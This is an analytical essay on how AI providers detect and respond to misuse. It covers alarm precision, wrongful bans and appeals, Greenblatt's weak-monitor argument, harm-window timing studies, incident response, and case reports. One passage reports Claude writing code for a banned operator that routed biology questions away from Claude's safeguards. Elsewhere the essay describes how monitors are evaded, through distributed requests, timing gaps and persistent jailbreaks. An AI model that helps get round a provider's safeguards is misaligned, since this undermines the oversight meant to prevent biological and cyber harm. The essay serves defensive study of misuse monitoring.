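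This saves reviewers a lot of work, but most of the work that remains is on false alarms. In the hardest collection, the top 10% contained about 919 alerts, so under 5% of those were real. Discarding nine-tenths of the alarms can raise precision at most tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, for example.

The number of different rules triggered was the most useful property on average. Rarity and irregular timing, taken alone, did no better than chance, which fits the doubts about treating unusual behaviour as a sign of misuse. For an AI provider, an account that asks about forged documents, money transfers and dating profiles in the same week might be more suspicious than one flagged five times for the same kind of dark fiction. Grouping alarms also saves time, because a reviewer who recognises that the fiction comes from a novelist can dismiss all of the novelist's alarms at once.

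The best version of the method scores each alert using the alerts before and after it, so it has to wait, for example half an hour. A version that uses only earlier alerts can work immediately, but its AUC was 17% lower. Attackers who know the method can leave long gaps between steps to try to evade it. Only one of the eight collections included ordinary activity from a real company, and Uetz and colleagues did not test whether the ranking makes analysts less tired.

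Grouping alarms by account is also less effective when misuse is spread across several providers, because each provider sees only a few of the alarms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform and that an operator may use different AI models for different parts of the work. Grouping can also be unfair to heavy users, who collect more false alarms because they have more conversations, so the provider should compare the number of alarms with the amount of use.

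A provider can also rank alarms by the damage they might represent. If a reviewer has time for only one case, a 1% chance of a biological weapon should come before near-certain spam. But this ranking depends on the detector's estimate of harm before anyone has investigated, and the severity scores in Uetz and colleagues' test show how poor such estimates can be. A provider that reads only the highest-ranked cases never learns what it is missing among the rest. Reading a small random sample of those could reveal missed cases, but when real cases are very rare, a small sample will usually contain none.

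### The same arithmetic for refusals

If the detector in the invented example blocked conversations instead of sending them to reviewers, its precision would be the same. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would block about 100,000 harmless conversations a day to stop 99 harmful ones. The provider would need no reviewers, but the false alarms would interrupt users.

Blocking may still use less human time overall. If each innocent user spends two minutes rephrasing the question, together they lose about 3,300 hours a day, while reviewers would need 16,700. But a provider has to pay its reviewers and not its users, so it has less reason to count the users' lost hours. Blocking also mostly affects people whose ordinary work lies within the safety margin, such as biologists and security researchers.

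A filter can refuse so few queries that the public hardly notices it, yet still be wrong in most of its refusals. The final classifier system in Cunningham and colleagues' study refused 0.05% of live queries. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which only 100 are harmful. At a 0.05% refusal rate, the system would refuse 5,000 queries a day, and at least 98% of those refusals would be mistakes.

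Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. The earlier rule for blocking requests also works for any action against a flagged user. The action is worthwhile when p/(1 − p) exceeds V/H, where p is the precision of the flags, V is what an innocent person loses, and H is the harm that a correct action prevents. At a precision of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 mistakes for every correct action. Blocking a question about nerve agents easily passes this test if a mistake takes five minutes of a student's time and a correct block might save lives. A ban prevents more harm because it also stops later requests, but an innocent user who is banned can lose far more than five minutes. A provider should therefore usually require much better evidence for a ban than for a block.

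*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies the same problem in network security. It notes that acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes a "waiting-time" policy as a middle course. An AI provider following this policy would watch an account after its first flag and act only if more evidence appeared. Each new piece of independent evidence raises the precision, but the user can go on misusing the model in the meantime.

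### Correcting a wrong block or a wrong ban

The three kinds of mistake in the table differ in how much harm they do and in whether anyone can undo it.

| Mistake | What an innocent person loses | How the mistake comes to light | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong block | One answer, or some of its quality if there is a fallback | The user sees it at once, if the service shows it | The user rephrases the question or tries another service |
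| Wrong ban | The account, saved work and any software that depends on the account | The user notices, but may not learn the reason | The provider has to accept an appeal |
| Wrong police report | Privacy, and possibly an investigation | The person may not know about it | The provider cannot take the information back |

A wrong block is easy to correct only if the user knows about it. Anthropic's switch to visible fallbacks, reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), therefore also makes wrong blocks easier to correct.

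A banned user has to persuade the provider, which is difficult without knowing the accusation. If reviewers often reach decisions they can't justify correctly, as Moosmann and colleagues found, even a user who gets an explanation may argue against the wrong reason.

Anthropic reports that from July to December 2024 it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, so about 4% of appeals succeeded. From January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts and received 398,000 appeals, equal to about 3.5% of the number of bans. It overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. Between the two periods, the number of bans grew about tenfold and the success rate of appeals more than doubled. The higher success rate might mean that the newer bans were less accurate, but Anthropic may also have become more willing to restore accounts.

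Neither success rate measures how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans in that half-year, which would be the error rate if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. If the users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, because spammers who open hundreds of accounts have little reason to appeal any of the bans. Some accounts were also banned for breaking other terms, such as the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so the figures don't measure how well it detects dangerous misuse.

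An appeal can fail for the same reason as the original decision, because a reviewer who trusts the record that led to the ban will repeat any error in it, just as an AI reviewer may repeat the errors of the first filter. On OpenAI's user forum, in a thread titled *Account Deactivated*, support staff confirmed that a known problem had wrongly deactivated some accounts. A user in the thread complained that OpenAI was meanwhile rejecting appeals without explanation. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, support staff told a suspended user that OpenAI might have processed the appeal before fixing a mass suspension. These are individual complaints, and support staff did not say in their replies how many appeals OpenAI wrongly rejected.

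## How the timing of harm decides which approach suffices

Whether a provider can afford to wait for more evidence depends on how many answers the harm takes and how soon the harm follows.

### Many chances to catch one user

Aidan O'Gara argued in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023) that disasters would be easier to prevent if AI systems kept working as intended when someone tried to fool them. O'Gara saw this as one layer of defence among several. Jailbreaks could defeat the monitors meant to detect misuse as well as the model's own refusals. Researchers had published thousands of papers on resisting such attacks over ten years, but attackers had quickly broken most of the defences.

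Ryan Greenblatt replied in January 2024, in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, that a provider might prevent a catastrophe even if each check is easy to fool. He assumes that an amateur who wants to build a biological weapon needs many hours of expert advice and therefore has to send hundreds of requests or more. The provider needs to notice the misuse in only one of them.

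If a harm takes N requests and the provider catches each one with probability p, then

chance of catching the user = 1 − (1 − p)^N

because (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N requests pass unnoticed. Greenblatt's example uses a weak monitor that catches only 5% of a skilled attacker's requests. Over 100 requests, it would catch the attacker 99.4% of the time. Over ten requests it would do so 40% of the time, and for a single request the chance is just 5%. To have a 99% chance of catching someone whose project takes seven requests, a monitor would have to catch about half of all harmful requests.

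Greenblatt would remove sensitive biology from the main model's training data and offer it only through a separate service, where users show identification and pay more. Several different monitors would score each exchange, and experts would read the most suspicious ones, for instance the top 0.1%. If they found someone working on a weapon, the provider would ban that person permanently and inform the FBI. The model would also refuse requests for help with weapons, but the plan does not depend much on this.

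### The cost of a delay

The formula counts a catch on the very last request as a success. That is right only if the system withholds the answer to that request. A provider that acts later gives the user time to send more. If the response comes L requests after the flag, only a flag on one of the first N − L requests is early enough, so

chance of stopping the user in time = 1 − (1 − p)^(N − L)

The table gives the results for a monitor that catches 5% of harmful requests.

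| Requests the harm takes | No delay | Delay of 10 requests | Delay of 50 requests | Delay of 90 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99% | 92% | 40% |
| 900 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Only upfront refusal can have zero delay, because it withholds the flagged answer itself. With detect and respond, L is at least 1, so this approach cannot prevent harm that requires only a single answer, however good the detector is. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* quotes a comment with an extreme example, which is that no amount of surveillance would help if someone could destroy the universe by snapping their fingers.

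The faster a user sends requests, the more answers they get before a reviewer can act. Someone who sends 23 requests a day gets about 46 more answers during a two-day review. A program that sends ten requests a second gets 6,000 answers in the ten minutes it takes a reviewer to read the first alert.

Greenblatt suggests shortening the delay by pausing users who have many requests waiting for review and by sending moderately suspicious requests to a weaker model. For example, the provider might have people read only the most suspicious 0.2% of requests but divert the most suspicious 2% to the weaker model. The provider can take these measures on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban because they are easy to reverse.

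The formula suits a project like building a weapon, where an attacker who has completed 99 of 100 steps may not have hurt anyone. In fraud, every message might find a victim, so the damage depends on how many requests get through before the provider acts. That number averages about 1/p + L, where p is the chance that a request is flagged and L is the number of requests sent between the first flag and the provider's response. If p is 5%, the first flag comes at around the 20th request. If L is 100, a fraudster who planned to send 1,000 requests gets through about 120, and the provider prevents about 88% of the damage, although it acts too late to protect the first victims.

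### Where the calculation can fail

All these figures hold only if a ban ends the project. Someone who opens a new account still has what they learned from the model under the old one. At a detection rate of 5%, a project of 100 requests would lead to about five bans, so someone with six accounts could expect to finish it. The fraudster in the example would need nine accounts. Greenblatt's plan therefore relies on identity checks and the threat of prosecution as much as on the monitors.

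The formula also assumes that each request is an independent chance to catch the user, but an attacker who has found a way to evade the monitor can use it again. Suppose that 20% of attackers have a jailbreak the monitor never detects, and that it catches 6.25% of requests from everyone else. The average detection rate is still 5% per request. But over 100 requests, the monitor catches only about 80% of attackers instead of 99.4%, and extending this to 1,000 requests would barely raise that share.

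Experiments by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues suggest that a monitor's misses are correlated, since later requests in a long conversation did little to raise the chance of a flag. When an attacker split a task within one conversation, a standard monitor caught it essentially every time at modest false positive rates, but it caught only 20% of attacks spread over several accounts. On average, it flagged the single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still gaining access, whereas a distributed attack could be almost complete before it was flagged.

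Greenblatt proposes using monitors that differ from one another to address the problem of repeated misses. Some would check only the prompt and others only the answer, and the system could choose at random which ones to run. Attackers could not easily search for a method that fools them all, because each failed attempt might get them banned. Before relying on the plan, the provider would have experts in biology and AI try to get 50 varied weapons requests past the monitors. The experts could practise on a copy built from downloadable models, as a real attacker might. The plan would pass only if they were very likely to get caught.

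O'Gara accepted that simple monitoring might work well but pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. New attacks, especially ones using images, might get past monitors more than 95% of the time, which would push p below the 5% in Greenblatt's example. At p = 1%, the chance of catching someone over 100 requests falls to 63%. Having people read everything would avoid this weakness, but O'Gara estimated that it would cost at least $6.25 a month for a typical subscriber paying $20. A provider therefore needs automated monitors to choose what people read, and it has to spend more on reviewers when those monitors are easier to fool.

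Even a very good chance of stopping each attacker may not be enough if there are many. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. Greenblatt anticipates this objection and proposes requiring the provider to shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into attempts to build weapons with the model are open. If attackers came one at a time, the provider would have about a 98% chance of catching four before anyone succeeded. If all 200 started together, the provider would flag about ten of them on their first request.

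This is a good answer as long as reviewers and investigators work faster than the attackers. But a shutdown also takes the service away from every legitimate biologist, which the formula leaves out.

### If fewer requests are enough

The number of requests needed to cause harm is the most doubtful part of the argument. Greenblatt acknowledges that a model might occasionally give such good advice, or point someone to such a useful source, that 1 to 30 requests would be dangerous. Greenblatt thinks this would probably not help much with a biological weapon, but recognises that the disagreement might depend on whether it would.

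A commenter on the post expected AI to surpass human experts in some of these fields. The commenter thought a handful of requests might then be enough, and governments with skilled attackers would have more reason to target the model. Greenblatt agreed, but thought AI might already have transformed the world by then. He made an exception for narrow tools, such as those that design proteins, and thought a person might be able to check every request to them.

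A provider can't be sure which case it faces. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that a weapon takes 100 requests and a 10% chance that one answer is enough, detection with Greenblatt's monitor would fail about 10.5% of the time. Nearly all of those failures would come from the one-answer case, so doubling the monitor's detection rate would barely help. This is a strong reason to keep upfront refusal for biological weapons even if Greenblatt is probably right about how much help an attacker needs.

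One instruction to an AI agent can lead to hundreds of actions. The intruder at Hugging Face took more than 17,000. A monitor that checks each action has many chances to stop an attack, even if a person typed only one prompt, so N should count the points at which the system can check and intervene rather than the prompts. But an agent can pass hundreds of these points in minutes, so the same delay in responding lets through far more of the attack.

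For cybercrime, Greenblatt considers the total number of requests from all criminals. Thousands of people already hack for a living, and a model not much better than they are does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. A provider that wanted to keep the damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 harmful requests, at about $1,000 of damage each. This makes occasional failures much more acceptable than in biology. The argument is weaker for a model as skilled at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, which might enable an attack that no amount of cheap labour could.

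### Protection, detection and reaction

Computer security has an older way of describing the race between an attacker and a defender. In *Time-based security explained* (1998) and the book *Time Based Security* (1999), the security consultant Winn Schwartau proposed measuring every part of a defence in time. A system is secure if

P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds, D is how long it takes to detect an attack and R is how long it takes to react. A safe that takes an hour to cut open is adequate if an alarm can bring the police in ten minutes.

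In a later article, Schwartau describes a jewellery shop with an ordinary glass window. A hammer breaks it at once, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers expect to have two minutes before the police arrive. The shop's exposure is D + R, or 121 seconds, and its owner must consider how much the robbers could steal in that time. Schwartau recommends that network owners also assume P is zero, since nobody knows how long a firewall will hold against a new attack.

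Slow reaction can waste fast detection, as in Schwartau's example of a network intrusion. A system detects the intrusion in 10 seconds, but it takes 2 minutes to notify someone, 5 for that person to reach a computer and 2 to fix the problem. The intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds, almost all of it after detection. Schwartau adds that notification can sometimes take 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

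This happens outside computing too. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane and told ground control about it. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without an escort from the Swiss air force, which didn't operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

In AI misuse, P corresponds to the harm window, the time from a task's first harmful step to the completion of the harm. The task itself takes some of this time, as when a scammer has to win a victim's trust. Refusals can lengthen the window, since testers needed many hours to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers. A refusal system that eventually breaks can still give detection enough time to work, but only if the attacker practises on the provider's own system and the provider notices the failed attempts during those hours.

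Providers should apply Schwartau's rule with some caution because it uses one number for each quantity, while real reaction times vary. If the median time to detect and react equals the harm window, about half of the responses will come too late. A provider needs to know how long its slowest cases take, including those that begin on a Friday evening.

### How fast intruders move

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises 2025 investigations of real intrusions by Google's security business, Mandiant. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder was in a network before anyone noticed, rose from 11 days to 14. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got remote IT jobs under false pretences. Mandiant (2026) attributes most of the increase in the overall median to these long operations.

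Other intruders have become much faster. Some criminal groups break into networks, then hand their access to another group that carries out the main attack, such as ransomware. In 2022, the median time between the break-in and the handover was more than 8 hours. By 2025, it was 22 seconds, because the first group increasingly installed the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher advises defenders to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent.

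CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The average for criminals fell to 29 minutes in 2025, which the company describes as 65% faster than the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes.

Mandiant and CrowdStrike sell protection against such attacks, and their figures cover only the intrusions they know about. The figures do not contradict each other because they measure different things, and an intruder can reach a second computer in half an hour and then stay hidden for four months. A short dwell time does not always mean that defenders detected the intruder quickly, because a ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands money.

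These figures describe activity on a victim's network, which an AI provider usually cannot see, but they give a rough idea of how quickly the provider would have to act. If someone uses a model to direct a live intrusion, an overnight review of conversations would come many hours after the average criminal had reached a second computer. Even a reviewer who took ten minutes per alert would need to start almost immediately. In the fastest cases, only an automatic response could be fast enough.

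In a long operation, the provider has weeks to notice a pattern and may notice it before the victim does. The organisations in Mandiant's cases found the first evidence themselves only 52% of the time. But Anthropic keeps conversations from its most capable models for 30 days, about a quarter of the length of a 122-day operation. Kutscher describes the same problem on company networks, where one kind of hidden software remained for nearly 400 days while standard logs went back only 90.

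### Accurate monitors with poor timing

The usual measures of a detector's accuracy do not show whether it would catch misuse before the harm occurs. Pramod and colleagues tested this with 17 monitor configurations and about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, most of them written by a language model. In some transcripts, a user split a harmful task into requests that looked innocent. In others, someone else planted a harmful instruction in material that the agent read.

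For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a harm window. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside this window. In one 72-message transcript about a scheme to steal passwords, the window opens at message 25, when the agent begins to send a deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when it passes on the stolen data.

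The table shows results for four of the monitors on the divided tasks. The researchers let each one flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful tasks flagged at any point | Harmful tasks first flagged inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without the history | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
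| The agent's latest action, given the history | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations from the history, selected by a separate step | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the best overall score by the usual standard had the worst timing. It flagged 96% of harmful tasks, but only 17% at the right time. Monitors that focused on the agent's actions had better timing, but even the best of them raised its first flag at the right time in only half of the tasks.

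Almost all the badly timed flags were too early. Monitors often flagged preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and the monitor that judged overall intent often flagged the user's request just before the agent committed to it. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as correct raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

This makes the result less alarming for detect and respond than it appears from the scores. If a flag only asks a person to look at an account, an early flag gives that person more time. Early flags are a bigger problem for a system that blocks automatically, because it would interrupt the user before there was much evidence of harm. A reviewer who looks too early may also see only ordinary preparation and dismiss the alert. The provider then needs a way to reopen the case if something more suspicious follows.

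Pramod and colleagues also count a flag as false if the agent refuses to help as soon as the harm becomes apparent. On most models, the monitors that focused on actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. These flags are mistakes if the purpose is to stop the agent from doing harm, but a provider looking for dangerous users might want to know about a refused attempt.

The window can end too late. In the password example, the agent collects passwords and logs in with them before message 68. A flag shortly before that message would count as timely, even though someone would already have lost control of an account.

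The timing scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each monitor's sensitivity using the same harmless transcripts on which they measured its false positive rate. When they set the sensitivity in advance, the share of divided tasks flagged inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average for one of the main models. A false positive rate of 10% is also far too high for a large service, and at 2% most of the main monitors had no usable setting. AI models marked where the harm began, and in a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The study is better evidence that an accurate monitor can have poor timing than of how any commercial monitor performs.

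*StepShield* (2026) found a similar problem when testing detectors for rogue agents, which depart from their instructions without a user asking them to. A detector based on 847 text patterns found 86% of the harmful cases, but its timing was no better than choosing a step at random. It usually fired about five steps before anything went wrong, because the patterns also matched harmless code.

Combining evidence across accounts can help detect misuse earlier. In simulated traffic, the system by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues flagged distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor. At the 99th percentile, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. In a long fraud, this would spare some victims, but 25 steps may be enough to complete a short intrusion.

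### When help arrives and when someone gets hurt

A provider may have to act months before anyone is injured. Once a model has explained the last step someone needs, closing the account does not take that knowledge away. Police may still have time to stop an attack, but the provider can no longer withhold the help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that stopping the source of harmful outputs may prevent further damage without undoing the consequences of outputs that people have already acted on.

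The gap between help and injury is longest in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience who worked on tasks resembling the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use leading AI models from mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off, while the others could use only the rest of the internet.

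Participants with AI averaged 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 over the study. Four of the 77 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%), but the AI group progressed further through most of the individual steps. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from a decrease to more than a doubling.

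This supports Greenblatt's assumption that a novice needs a lot of help. If someone sent 900 requests, a monitor that caught 0.5% of them would have a 99% chance of flagging at least one. Even if the provider took a week to respond, the chance of responding in time would be about 98%. These figures are too high, because many of the requests would concern ordinary laboratory work and look innocent, and because the participants had no reason to hide what they were doing.

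The study provides less evidence about today's models, which may give correct advice sooner and so reduce the number of requests. It also provides little evidence about a trained biologist who is missing one piece of information and would not need to ask the first 800 questions.

AI helps novices more with answering questions than with doing laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a range of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. The two studies used different tasks and models, but together they suggest that people can acquire useful knowledge well before they can apply it. Laboratory work gives others time to intervene, but a provider that counts on this delay needs someone else to find the user.

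Detecting misuse and closing the account can prevent more harm when the model is carrying out an attack than when it has already explained how to carry one out, because the criminal keeps the explanation. If an agent is operating a criminal's tools inside a network, closing the account removes the operator. The criminal keeps any malware the agent has written and any passwords it has stolen, but has to continue without the agent.

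### Five harms compared

The table applies these distinctions to five kinds of misuse. The entries are rough judgements, since only the biology row's number of requests is supported by an experiment, and that experiment did not measure what an expert would need.

| Harm | Requests needed | Delay between help and injury | Can anyone undo the harm? | Which approach suffices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
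| Biological weapons help | Probably hundreds for a novice; perhaps very few for an expert | Weeks or months | No | Upfront refusal for the most dangerous help; detection alone is too risky |
| Network intrusion | From a few to thousands of actions | Minutes in a live attack; weeks or more if the user is preparing tools | Partly: the owner can restore systems but cannot recall stolen data | Detection for slow preparation; automatic blocking for live attacks |
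| Fraud | Often hundreds of messages | Days or weeks for a scam that builds trust | Sometimes, if a bank recovers the money | Usually detect and respond |
| Influence campaigns | Often hundreds of posts | Days or months | Partly: a platform can remove posts after people have seen them | Usually detect and respond |
| Abusive images | One | Almost none | No | Upfront refusal |

In biology, a long delay before injury is not enough to justify waiting to detect misuse instead of refusing up front. The provider could probably detect novices in time, but it can't rule out an expert who needs only one answer, and the possible harm is too large to accept that risk.

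The right approach to network intrusion depends on how fast the attacker works. A provider that reviews alerts overnight will do reasonably well against someone who spends three weeks developing malware, because it has many chances to notice. But someone who directs an agent through a company's network may finish before a reviewer opens the alert, so the same review would fail to stop them.

Detecting and responding to misuse works best against fraud. A romance scam takes weeks, which gives the provider time to detect it, and refusing to translate affectionate messages would inconvenience far more innocent people than criminals. Some victims may still lose money before the provider acts, so this approach reduces the total harm but doesn't prevent all of it. It works less well against a fraud that needs only one convincing forgery, such as a fake invoice for a large payment.

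An influence campaign also usually needs many posts, because one misleading post rarely changes much. A provider that blocked all political persuasion would refuse a lot of legitimate speech. Timing matters more close to an election. If a campaign begins two days before the vote, a review that takes a week cannot affect the result, even if it identifies everyone involved.

An abusive image, such as a sexual image of a real person made without consent, is itself the harmful product. The user can copy and share it within seconds, and removing it from one website does not remove it from another. Detection can help the provider find the person responsible and prevent further images, but it cannot protect the victim of the first one.

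## Containing misuse after it is found

When a provider discovers misuse, closing the account may stop very little of it. The user may have other accounts, the account may belong to an innocent customer whose key someone stole, and anything the model has already written is on a computer the provider does not control. Security teams face similar problems on company networks and have developed procedures for them, called incident response.

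### The incident response cycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides incident response into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as deciding who may shut down a system. The response itself consists of Detect, Respond and Recover.

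The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases that ended with a review. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new guide advises teams to share lessons as soon as they learn them.

During the response, containment keeps the incident from spreading, and eradication removes whatever would let the attacker continue, such as malware or a hijacked account. The guide also distinguishes notification, which is formally telling the people affected, from information sharing, which is usually voluntary and helps other organisations recognise the same attacker. The table matches these steps to actions an AI provider can take.

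| Step | What an AI provider can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Confirm the misuse and search for related accounts | See what the user does outside the service |
| Contain | Suspend the account, revoke a stolen key or restrict the user to a weaker model | Stop malware that is already running elsewhere |
| Eradicate | Close linked accounts and repair the safeguard that failed | Delete code the user has saved, or take back knowledge |
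| Notify and share | Warn victims it can identify; give other companies the attacker's web addresses and methods | Warn victims it cannot identify, or make other companies act |
| Recover | Give a hijacked account back to its owner and check that the repair works | Restore a victim's data, money or privacy |

A company that owns the network under attack can do most of what the last column rules out. For example, it can rebuild an infected server from a clean backup, while an AI provider has to rely on the victim to do so. Even the victim may not have a clean backup. In 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude to attack political parties and media organisations planted malicious code in one victim's backups, so that restoring them would infect the system again.

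Security teams sometimes let an attacker continue in an isolated copy of a system to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that waiting can be dangerous, because the attacker might break into other systems in the meantime. Waiting is harder for an AI provider to justify, since leaving the account open means continuing to supply the attacker with a model. Restricting the account to a weaker model reduces that help, but a user who notices the change may leave before the provider has found the other accounts involved.

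### How far the harm had gone

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several, the users had already done a lot of damage.

One was a Russian espionage operation whose operators matched public reporting on a hacking group called Midnight Blizzard. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, although some appeared only in their plans. They took email from at least eight organisations and copied the complete development software for a drone's vision system. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

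The operators also had AI agents automatically rewrite their malware when a security product recognised it, until the product no longer did. Closing the accounts ended Claude's help with this, but the operators still had the stolen records and the finished malware. Anthropic's description of the case gives no date for the first harmful request or for the ban, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the response took.

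In another case, suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money, obtained companies' API keys. These keys let software use an AI model and bill the customer for it. The suspects used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation.

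The key's owner or Anthropic could have revoked the key almost immediately once they noticed the misuse, so for nearly all of the three weeks neither had noticed it. Misuse of a stolen key is harder to notice because the attacker's requests are mixed with the customer's and appear under the customer's name. The hacktivist went further and rotated requests among several stolen keys, in a campaign that ran for a month and reached the internal systems of at least 14 organisations.

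Revoking a key may also achieve little if the thief can steal the next one. Anthropic describes criminals who offered cheap access to AI models and persuaded customers to install malware that collected their passwords and login sessions. When a victim reset an account, the malware sent the criminals the new session. The provider can limit the misuse by revoking each stolen session, but the thefts can continue until someone removes the malware from the customer's computer.

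Other attacks by suspected ShinyHunters members moved much faster. In one, they went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review the next morning would have been too late to prevent the takeover but might still have reduced the damage, because the attackers went on to copy the victim's internal databases. In another attack, they used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

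One of the biological cases began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The research aimed to find changes that would make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work is dual use because it can also help develop vaccines. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic still investigated, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

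Investigators found that the requests came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. In this case, the refusal limited the harm and gave the investigators their lead. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

In a second biological case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models had restricted this work to its weakest models, which the company judges gave mostly clerical help. The response was slow, but the upfront refusals had already limited the harm that could occur in the meantime.

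Anthropic had more time to respond to a French advertising company that used Claude to run about 70 fake news websites. The company had published at least 8,913 articles by the time Anthropic closed its account, but few real readers seem to have noticed them. AI providers can see an influence campaign while its organisers are still writing the material, whereas a social network usually sees it only after publication.

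The organisers of a network of fake dating apps reached at least 25,000 users in two weeks, using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude's instructions did not reveal that the app was charging people who thought they were talking to a human.

### Bans and the users who return

After the chikungunya investigation, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the users' location, and informed other AI companies and governments. The platform's operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

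The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. A test submitted prompts that Claude would normally refuse and failed if they reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had described as a remedy for excessive refusals. The response briefly interrupted the users' access but did not end the virus research, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results.

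A simple formula shows what a provider gains from banning someone who keeps coming back. If it takes D days on average to find each new account, and the user needs R days to replace a banned one, then

share of time with access = D / (D + R)

If the provider takes 21 days to find each account (D = 21) and the user takes three days to replace it (R = 3), the user has access 87.5% of the time. Finding accounts in three days would reduce this to 50%, as would making each replacement take 21 days. Doing both would reduce it to 12.5%. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the user has only one account at a time.

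Large organisations can avoid even a short interruption when their accounts are banned. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set it already had, so R in the formula was close to zero.

Anthropic tries to work out which organisation controls a group of suspicious accounts and ban them all at once. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, but criminals have ways around them. One group in Anthropic's report sent victims to a false verification page that passed their details to the real one. The victims completed genuine identity checks, and the criminals took over the verified sessions.

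OpenAI has also reported that operators returned after being disrupted. In October 2025, it described new accounts working for "Stop News", a Russian influence operation it had disrupted a year earlier. The operators now used ChatGPT to write scripts, as well as prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI also linked people it had banned from ChatGPT the year before to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. Neither company could have seen the whole sequence from its own records.

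It is often hard to tell whether a new network is an old one returning. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of banned accounts that probably originated in China. A social media account connected to one group had shared images used in an operation that OpenAI exposed in 2025, but OpenAI considered this too little evidence to link the group to that operation. The other group had prepared for losing Facebook accounts by creating backups and keeping its activities separate, which would also make a return harder to recognise.

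Some users who lose access to a model do not need to regain it, because they can continue without it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help. The same reports mentioned Chinese models running on local computers, which no American provider could switch off.

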